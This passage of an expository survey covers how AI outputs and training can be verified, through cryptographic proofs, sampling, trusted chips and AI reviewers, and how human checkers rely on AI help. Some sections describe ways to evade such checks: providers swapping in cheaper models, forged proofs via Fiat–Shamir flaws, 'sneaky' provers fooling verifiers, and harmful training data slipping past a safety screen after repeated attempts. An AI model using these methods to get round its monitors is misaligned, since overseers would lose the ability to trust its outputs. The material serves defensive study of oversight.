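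A provider could save money by proving only some replies. If a proof costs 72 times as much as a reply, proving one reply in 100 raises the computing bill by about 72%. A provider that used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies would have a 99.4% chance of failing at least one of 100 random checks. The customer would have to choose which replies to check after receiving them, since otherwise the provider could use the right model only for the replies it knew would be checked.

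### Ordinary programs and training runs

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, can prove that almost any program ran correctly. A programmer writes in a language such as Rust, a compiler translates the program into instructions for a simple processor, and the zkVM proves that each instruction was executed correctly. This is convenient but computationally demanding. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the typical overhead of succinct proofs at 1,000 times or more, and a zkVM must also prove the processor's bookkeeping, such as which instruction came next and what each memory cell held. Proof systems for language models avoid much of this extra work because most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, which sumcheck handles directly.

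Proving a training run is harder than proving a reply because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system, Kaizen, that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a million steps would take 28 years. But proving time depends heavily on the method and the type of network. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), another system, zkDL, proves a step in under a second for a different network of about the same size.

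Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it changes only a small add-on to a large model. Xia and colleagues report that one system takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would then take up to three days, which might be acceptable for a model that many people will use. Proving the training of a large model from scratch still takes far too much computation with these methods.

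Liang and colleagues need less computation because they prove a test score instead of the training. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, because a trainer who knew the questions in advance could train the model on them. The trainer then proves the model's score. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimate 41 to 59 seconds of proving time by adding up measurements of the main operations. Their estimate for 13 billion parameters is 131 seconds. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed proofs of benchmark results, but at a time when proving even small language models was slow.

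### Reruns, samples and trusted chips

Anyone who has the weights can rerun the model and compare the replies. A client that lacks the computing power can ask two servers to run it, as long as both use exactly the same arithmetic. If their answers differ, the client asks each server for a hash of its intermediate results halfway through. If the hashes match, the servers must have diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The client keeps halving the interval and can find the first disagreement among a billion steps in about 30 rounds. It then runs that step itself to learn which server was wrong. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version of this method for AI models. The method works if at least one server is honest, but it can't reveal a fault in software that both servers use.

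Another approach is to check a random sample of the work. In the main method of Anchuri and colleagues, the provider commits to the value of every neuron in the network. The client picks a random output neuron, checks that its value follows from its inputs and the agreed weights, then does the same for one of those inputs, and so on back to the prompt. Checking a single random neuron would not be enough, because two models' values often differ only in the later layers. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and in experiments the check always caught a substituted model that behaved very differently from the agreed one. A few natural ways of forging the values also failed, but a provider that searches for other ways may find one, and no theorem rules that out.

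*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives cryptographic proofs for randomly chosen layers, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. If a model has 80 layers and the proofs cover eight, a provider that cheats in one layer escapes detection 90% of the time, although repeated checks would eventually catch it.

Trusted hardware is faster than any cryptographic proof. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded.

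| Method | Extra work for the provider | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user reruns the model | None, but the provider must share the weights | The user's own hardware and software |
| Two servers and a referee | A second run and some hashing | At least one server is honest |
| Random samples | Very little for neurons, more for proofs of layers | The provider cheats often enough, or badly enough, for the sample to show it |
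| Trusted hardware | Very little | The chip's maker and design, and that nobody has extracted the key |
| Succinct proof | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original work for recent language-model systems | The cryptography, the verifier program and the rules it enforces |

For most commercial uses, trusted hardware or occasionally rerunning the computation is probably good enough. A succinct proof is more useful when the parties distrust each other's hardware and the provider won't share its weights, as might happen between rival companies or governments.

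### Valid proofs of false claims

Faulty software can let a succinct proof of a false claim pass. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) classified 141 vulnerabilities in working systems and objected to the common view that such proofs are "just math".

One kind of vulnerability is a missing constraint. To prove a computation, developers translate it into equations, and the verifier accepts any numbers that satisfy them. Suppose a program divides a by b, and the equation for this step is

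$$a = bq + r.$$

The developers also need the rule that the remainder r is less than b. Without it, a prover could claim that 17 divided by 5 is 2 with remainder 7. Even with this rule, a false answer can pass if the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 101, 5 × 41 is 3, so the prover could claim that 3 divided by 5 is 41 with remainder 0. The developers must therefore also limit the size of q. Sable uses numbers modulo a prime of about two billion, and Solberg proves that none of Sable's equations can wrap around.

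Ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs because an honest prover fills in the right numbers, so testers have to act as cheating provers. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) puts wrong values into the record of a program's run and checks whether the record still satisfies the equations. Several of the bugs in its benchmark involve unusual cases, such as division by zero, for which the RISC-V processor standard prescribes the answer −1. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that its own verifier rejected every proof in similar tests, in which testers changed one value by 1 or removed a constraint.

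Faults in the Fiat–Shamir step, in which the prover gets each challenge by hashing all the messages so far, can be just as serious. In the earlier sumcheck example, the true sum is 16 and the prover claims 17. If the developers forgot to include the prover's first message in the hash, the prover can work out the first challenge, say 5, before writing that message. The true value at X = 5 is 26, so the prover needs a line that equals 26 at X = 5 and whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17. Modulo 101, this line is 60X + 29. The verifier accepts it, and the prover can answer honestly from then on.

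In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a prover who can choose the program may be able to prove a false output even when a standard proof system uses Fiat–Shamir as intended, with every message included in the hash.

A trusted setup can fail without anyone stealing its secret. In 2019 the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash disclosed that the currency's original setup had published some values it should have withheld, which would have let someone forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. The company had already fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Developers may also use a setup made only for testing. *Seal, Then Sample* used one for its measurements. This is fine for timing a system but would be unsafe in a commercial service.

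zkVMs have so much code that bugs are hard to avoid. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six of them by generating pairs of programs that should give the same result, combining each pair into one program with a known output, and then deliberately disrupting the run. They found eleven bugs in three zkVMs. One of these earned a $50,000 reward, although experts had audited the software before.

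A flawless zkVM can still prove the wrong thing if the compiler is faulty. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) took known bugs in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, the compiler software that Rust builds on, and reproduced more than half of them on each of two zkVMs, SP1 and Jolt. In these cases, the compiler produced instructions that gave a wrong answer, and the zkVM correctly proved that those instructions gave that answer. This is Thompson's problem, caused by an accident rather than an attacker. Proving the compiled bytes correct, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6, would solve it here too.

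### Verifiers that a proof assistant has checked

Developers can remove some of these faults by proving in Lean that a verifier accepts only true claims. Constantin reports that Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team wrote its main guarantees as Lean proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++. The Lean proofs cover the slow verifier, and both verifiers gave the same answer on every test proof. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. If the verifier is sound, a bug in that program can't get a false claim accepted, but it could leak the weights.

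As Pogorelec notes, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. The company Succinct had Claude write Lean proofs for a cryptographic protocol, and found that people may have to check a thousand lines of statements for a full protocol. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* still describes this as much easier than checking every argument in the protocol's paper by hand. Claude also made a document that places each formal statement beside its English version, which speeds up the comparison.

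The fast programs that people run need proofs too. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, and AI systems then prove that it meets a mathematical specification. Their method adds the translation tools to the trusted base, alongside the Rust compiler.

Proof checkers and succinct proofs can now support each other. Lean can check a proof that a verifier is sound, and a succinct proof that Lean accepted a result can save people from rerunning Lean. The reasoning becomes circular if the only evidence that Lean accepted the verifier's soundness proof is a succinct proof checked by the same verifier. To avoid this, someone should run Lean directly on the soundness proof.

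### When the cryptography is the weak point

Even a perfectly written verifier depends on unproved assumptions about which calculations are infeasible. Pairing-based proofs, the shortest in common use, rely on a special operation on elliptic curves. Adding a point G on such a curve to itself s times is quick even when s is enormous, but finding s from G and the result should be practically impossible. The trusted setup publishes points calculated this way from its secret number, so anyone who could solve this problem could recover the number and forge proofs. zkLLMPoT has no secret setup, but its security also depends on this problem being hard, and a large enough quantum computer could solve it.

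Hash-based proofs, including those of Sable and FlashProve, depend on the security of their hash function instead. No known quantum attack breaks them, though they are larger. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 for Sable, counting the extra work Sable forces on a forger. If the hash function has no weakness, someone who computed a trillion hashes a second for a year would have about a 1 in 300 billion chance of forging a proof.

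Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5, 2026, about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies do not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They describe the weaknesses as mathematical rather than as bugs in particular programs. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

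Without knowing the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect pairing-based proofs. The news is mildly reassuring about hash-based proofs, because one of the NIST standards, the signature method SLH-DSA, depends entirely on hash functions. But Sable and FlashProve use different hash functions. As with Lean's kernel, a long record of surviving human attacks turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed.

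Recovering from such a break is harder than recovering from a bug in Lean. Lean users can run an old proof through a corrected kernel, but if somebody breaks the cryptography behind a succinct proof, the proof is no longer evidence that its claim is true. A reliable record that the proof existed before the break would help, but someone may have known about the weakness for months without announcing it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. An organization that needs its evidence to last should keep the original inputs and weights so that it can prove the claim again by another method.

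### What a proof could settle about AI work

If the verifier and the cryptography are sound, a succinct proof can establish which model produced a reply. An outside evaluator could use this to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. Constantin also suggests that regulators could check whether a provider's chips are serving approved models. This would work only for replies that come with proofs, and a provider could run an unapproved model on other chips without producing proofs. Regulators would need some other way to account for all of the provider's chips.

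A proof can also tie a model to its training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits to the data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the data and weights, for example to check whether the data included a certain copyrighted text. But a proof can't show that the data is accurate or that whoever collected it had permission.

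Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate for test scores as a broader guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a purpose. The questions may be poor, the model may behave differently outside the test, or the grading may be wrong. If an AI reviewer grades the answers, a succinct proof can show that the reviewer ran on them with the agreed instructions and gave a score of 92%, but people would still have to find out how often that reviewer is right.

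## Experiments on AI systems that review AI work

Researchers measure how often an AI reviewer's verdicts are right by testing it on work with known errors, which either the researchers planted or people found later. The reviewer's recall is the share of these errors it finds. Researchers also need to count false alarms, in which the reviewer objects to correct work. People wrote much of the work in these tests, but the same models now review work by AI systems.

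### Errors in code

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 code changes that had introduced security flaws into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave eight models each change and the rest of the project's code, but no description of the flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the cause correctly.

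| Model | Flaws found | Estimated cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

In about two-thirds of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong reason. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program might already have freed. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four reported that the program never freed the memory, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. A developer who followed either diagnosis could easily have left the real flaw in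 place.

OpenAI's security review tool lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 sol by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security review tool raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points on the changes it finished reviewing, but it cost about ten times as much and made 8.4 complaints per change instead of 2.5. Without a complete list of the flaws in each change, the researchers could not tell how many of the extra complaints were false alarms.

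Finding bugs in a whole project is much harder than finding one in a single change. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When two models audited each project in a single session, they found less than 1% of these bugs. *PROBE* then split the projects into small groups of files and ran a separate session for each group. This way, the best of ten models found 20.8% of the bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug on the list.

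Most of the other reports described real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of these reports, which matched nothing on the list. A person who graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with 93% of the panel's clear verdicts. The models reported wrong arithmetic and comparisons more often than the maintainers fixed them, and reported missing support for some kinds of input less often than the maintainers added it. A project that relied on these reviewers would therefore still have most of the bugs that its maintainers eventually chose to fix.

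In *CR-Bench* (2026), four code reviewers caught severe defects more often than minor ones, but they did worse when recognizing a defect required knowledge of the wider system.

Many comments from AI reviewers may waste people's time. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined the comments that 13 review tools left on 98 abandoned code changes. For 12 of the tools, on average fewer than 60% of the comments raised an important problem. However, the researchers relied partly on keywords to identify useful comments, which can miss some, and abandoned changes may attract worse comments than other changes do.

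### Asking for a counterexample

A model may miss a bug when asked to review code but find it when asked a more precise question. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reports several examples from its own work. In one, a bug had crashed a computer on Monad's test network. The company gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty function and a design document, and the model missed the bug in repeated trials. It also missed the bug when the company supplied a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, and its sketch was wrong. The model found the bug when the company asked for a counterexample to the specification.

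An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, missed a different bug in an ordinary review but found it while trying to construct a proof. GPT-5.4 found that bug in the same month without attempting a proof, as did Opus 4.8 three months later, so newer models may need less help. The evidence comes from only a handful of trials by a company committed to formal verification. The company also couldn't rule out that the newer models had seen its earlier work on the bug during training.

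Still, the result makes sense. With a specification, the model doesn't have to work out what the code should do, as it does in an ordinary review. A developer can also check a counterexample by running the code on it, which isn't possible with a model's opinion that the code looks fine. Category Labs adds that models sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample as soon as someone asks for one.

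### Errors in proofs and papers

AI reviewers of proofs both reject sound proofs and accept faulty ones, in proportions that vary widely between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on 247 sound proofs and 53 faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs, while DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the 53 faulty ones. Gemini 3.1 accepted no faulty proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the sound ones. Every model wrongly rejected more proofs than it wrongly accepted, partly because the test had nearly five times as many sound proofs as faulty ones.

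Research-level proofs are harder to judge. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary AI reviews missed the flaws embedded in ten proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. A system that checked the proofs step by step caught all ten flaws and passed 8 of 11 valid proofs. It did not pass the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. One, for instance, divided by numbers that its stated assumptions allowed to be zero, although experts would take them to be positive. Ten flaws are too few to establish a high detection rate, since a system that catches only three-quarters of flaws would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

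People also find it difficult to decide how much an error matters. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad, and two experts marked each solution out of seven. Their marks matched 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The experts still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks.

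When an AI system reviews new mathematics, there may be no expert marks to compare its verdicts with. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 open conjectures, chosen at random from recent papers, and got 125 proposed proofs and counterexamples. A new session of the same model accepted 84% of them. This figure doesn't show how many were correct, because no expert checked them and the reviewing session may have missed the same errors as the session that wrote them. Some counterexamples also seemed to exploit careless wording in the conjectures. One used the trivial group, which has only one element and which the conjecture was probably not meant to cover.

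How well AI reviewers detect errors in scientific papers depends heavily on the type of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The better one, Pixtral-Large, caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model caught a single case in which the text reversed a trend. The models found fewer errors when given both the text and the figures than when given the text alone. Newer models would probably do better overall, but someone who knew only a model's average detection rate would not know that it missed one type of error completely.

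### How researchers measure shared errors

A second AI reviewer helps most when it catches errors the first one misses. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so measuring this benefit takes more than counting how often they agree.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would pick the same one a third of the time. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On another, with 349 models and more answer choices, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong answer is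 more plausible than the others, but a user still gets the same wrong answer from both models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-choice questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Independent models would score 0. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with capability among 130 models.

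They also found that AI judges favor models like themselves. Nine models judged written answers without seeing the correct ones, and each gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own on multiple-choice questions, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although they scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize that an answer came from a similar model because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

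### Whether a different model helps

Recent models still share many errors. All eight models in the test by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 of 265 security flaws. If their errors were independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would be about 1 in 5,400, so even one such flaw would be unlikely. The researchers note that some flaws may be harder to find or that the grading may have been too strict. In the study by Paina and colleagues, other models found 87% of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of those it never found.

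AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Surprising events account for part of any such correlation because they mislead every forecaster in the same direction.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging figures, with the errors of three leading models overlapping by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the items two models both got wrong as a share of those either got wrong, and the two err equally often, the second model would repeat roughly 28% to 34% of the first one's errors. That is close to the 30% in the earlier invented example of two checkers, so a second model would catch most, but far from all, of what the first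 one missed.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviewers on AI-written work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Single reviews by various models found 20% to 40% of the planted errors on average. Only about a fifth to a third of the problems they reported matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real defects. Two reviews by new sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

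The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so using a stronger reviewer may explain much of the gain. Song also could not compare the records of the author model's reviews with its original output. People who can get two reviews should probably still use two different models, provided both are good, since the weakest outside reviewer in the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the author model.

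### What summaries leave out

People who can't read a long document often read an AI summary instead, and they can't tell from the summary alone whether it claims more than the document does. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they described. Most of the models made the findings sound more general than the originals did, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. For example, a summary might say that a drug helps patients with a disease when the paper says that it helped the adults in one trial. Three well-known models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases.

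Asking for quotations helps a little. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had four models summarize real financial filings and quote the passages that supported each claim. On average, about 93% of the quotations actually appeared in the filing. An ordinary text search can identify the ones that don't, without anyone trusting another AI system, but a quotation that does appear may still not support the claim.

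Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. A contract summary could contain only true sentences and accurate quotations and still leave out the clause that makes the contract a bad deal. Ahuja's test would not catch this, since it checked only whether the quoted passages existed. To find omissions, somebody has to read at least some of the originals. If 5% of summaries leave out something important, a careful person who reads 60 randomly chosen originals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such omission. Finding one shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify the other faulty summaries.

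### Using stated confidence to decide what to inspect

If an AI system's stated confidence predicts its errors, people can concentrate on the items with the lowest confidence. Ahuja tested this on six kinds of financial paperwork, including the summaries. He used half the cases to choose a confidence level above which people could skip items while leaving errors in no more than 1% of the output, then applied it to the other half. On average, people would have had to inspect 49% of the items, compared with all of them if the system had given no confidence levels.

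The method kept errors within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. When the models also checked their own answers, the share of answers to inspect fell to 44%, and the limit held in 16 of 20. Both versions therefore broke the limit in some combinations, although Ahuja describes self-checking as the only one that did, and a difference of one combination means very little. The average saving also includes a simple task, copying fields from a document, on which the models made no errors.

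A common measure of whether stated confidence is informative is the probability that a random correct item has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was about 0.63 across all the tasks and 0.52 for summaries, so stated confidence was almost useless for the summaries, where readers also have the most trouble noticing errors themselves.

Reviewers' severity labels are not much better at showing which complaints are correct. In Song's experiment, outside models labeled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of those that matched no planted error.

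### When the producer adapts to the reviewer

A producer that keeps trying may get faulty work past even a reviewer with a good record. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that harmful training data could pass a safety screen after enough attempts.

People face similar incentives. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models an author who divides effort between making a paper correct and making it look good. Reviewers properly check only a share of papers, and appearances matter for the rest. When proper checks are rare and AI tools make it easy to improve appearances, the author's best choice in the model is to put no effort into being correct. The argument is mathematical and has not been tested by experiment in the paper, and it leaves out the many authors who care about being right. The paper still gives sensible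 practical advice that AI reviewers should run code and check evidence, because a reviewer that only predicts human scores gives authors another score to optimize for.

Another response is to train the reviewer against a producer that tries to fool it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school math problems, and called the method a prover-verifier game. A large model sometimes acted as a "helpful" prover, which earned a reward for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and sometimes as a "sneaky" prover, which earned one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers retrained the verifier after each round, and over several rounds it became harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to check.

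With this method, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely to get the right answer. Training the verifier also required known correct answers, so the method doesn't directly apply to questions that nobody can answer. And a verifier that has learned to resist one sneaky prover may still be fooled by another. Amit and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to convince a verifier that people had proved sound.

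In a debate, the reviewer also hears from a model that argues against the producer. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge, a weaker model, could not read. The judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. But a program confirmed for the judge which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story, so part of the gain came from a mechanical check.

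The gains are less clear when nothing is hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debate worked better than having a single model argue for an assigned answer. But on tasks such as math and coding, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that same year that training models to win debates made a judge about four percentage points more accurate, while training a single model to persuade the judge did not. These results fit the theory that an opponent makes persuasion safer, but they come from older models and questions with known answers.

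### The case for using AI reviewers

Despite these weaknesses, AI reviewers are already worth using for many jobs because they are cheap. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 luna reviewed all 265 code changes for about $5 at estimated prices and correctly explained 147 security flaws that had got into widely used software. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that by February 2026 curl had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools. The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, added that people still had to sort through the findings.

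AI reviewers are also improving quickly. With the same software and settings, GPT-6 sol found all but four of the flaws that the older GPT-5.6 sol had found, and 58 more.

AI reviewers can also make judgments that no formal rule covers. Yang and colleagues needed to decide whether each model's explanation described the real cause of a flaw, which no proof checker could do, so they used Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 therefore graded its own reviews along with the others. But its verdicts matched those of an older Claude model on 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings. In 21 of 25 cases where the two models disagreed, the researchers sided with Opus 5.5.

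Anyone who plans to rely on an AI reviewer can first test it on hundreds of known errors, which is rarely practical with a human expert. But mistakes in the answer key can make the results misleading. In one of Ahuja's tasks, the models were asked whether a client was large enough to count as a professional investor. The client fell below every threshold, but the answer key listed it as meeting them. Two models lost marks for the right answer, while a third appeared perfect because its wrong answer matched the key. Ahuja's automated checks all passed, and he found the error only because the result looked implausible.

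## Experiments on people who check with AI help

An AI reviewer often only advises a programmer, doctor or court official, who makes the decision, so the number of errors that get through depends on how that person uses the advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. People with this bias may follow a machine's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. AI researchers often use "overreliance" to mean following wrong advice.

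Psychologists knew about both errors long before language models existed. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch, and some students also had a computer aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was less reliable than the gauges. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, so experience protected them only partly.

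### How the total depends on the AI

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person working alone catches 60% of errors. With an AI reviewer, the same person catches 80% of the errors that the AI flags but only 30% of those it passes, because a clean report makes them look less carefully. If the AI flags a share d of the errors, the person catches

$$0.8d + 0.3(1-d) = 0.3 + 0.5d.$$

| Errors the AI flags | Person with the AI | Person alone |
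|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 95% | 77.5% | 60% |

The AI's help does harm if it flags fewer than 60% of the errors. The person would catch 46% of the errors if the AI detected them at the rate of the weakest model in the test by Yang and colleagues, and 69% at the rate of the strongest.

If the AI flags more than 60% of the errors, the person catches more than they would alone, but fewer than someone who acted on every flag, because they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct warnings. Acting on every flag also means acting on every false alarm, which may be reason enough to keep the person. But with these numbers, the pair never catches more errors than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the person caught 45% of the errors that the AI passes, instead of 30%, the pair would catch more than either would alone whenever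 the AI flagged between about 43% and 69% of the errors.

A better AI can lower the total share of errors caught if people check less carefully. Suppose the AI improves from flagging 60% of errors to 70%, but the person then catches only 10% of the rest. The total is now 73%, which is lower than before if the person used to catch more than 32.5% of the errors the AI missed.

In a real experiment, automation bias would not explain all of a drop from 60% to 30%, because errors the AI misses may be hard for people too. Researchers therefore need to compare people with and without AI help on the same errors.

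### Whether people and AI do better together

Four experiments allow a comparison of people alone, AI alone and people with AI help. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted faults, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked more than 420 online participants about general knowledge, long texts and deception. For the last two experiments, the table covers only questions on which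 the AI had low confidence.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues: planted faults found | 50% (median) | 42% (average) | 50% (median) |
| Trial of physicians: diagnostic score | 74% | 16 points above people alone | 76% |
| Jain and colleagues: correct answers | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% with the best kind of help |
| Xu and colleagues: correct answers | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |

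Only Jain and colleagues found that people with AI help did clearly better than both people alone and AI alone, and only with one of the nine kinds of help they tried. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people with AI help beat AI alone by less than one question out of 122.

The developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they found only about a fifth of the faults it had missed, although those faults may have been harder to find. The experiment was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit or harm. ChatGPT's comments didn't save time either, as the median review took 42 minutes with them and 37 without. When the researchers secretly supplied a review that listed every planted fault, developers usually reported them all, but the median rose to 50 minutes because they still had to check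 each comment.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results for court paperwork. If a defendant never answers a lawsuit, the court may rule for the plaintiff, but someone should check that the claim meets the legal requirements. An AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and cut their time by more than a quarter. The researchers saw no sign that reviewers overlooked more problems. The assistant may have worked well because reviewers can easily confirm the details it points to, such as the date of the last payment.

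People and AI can also divide the work. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer when it was confident and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 of 1,918 sentences. This method was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. When the people had AI help, accuracy rose to 91.3%, but some of the gain may have come from practice, because the same pool of workers later reached 90.3% without help.

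Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing by dividing the work between people and AI. Together they got 69.3% of the questions right, compared with 68.9% for AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people would have raised the score to about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

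### When the AI is wrong

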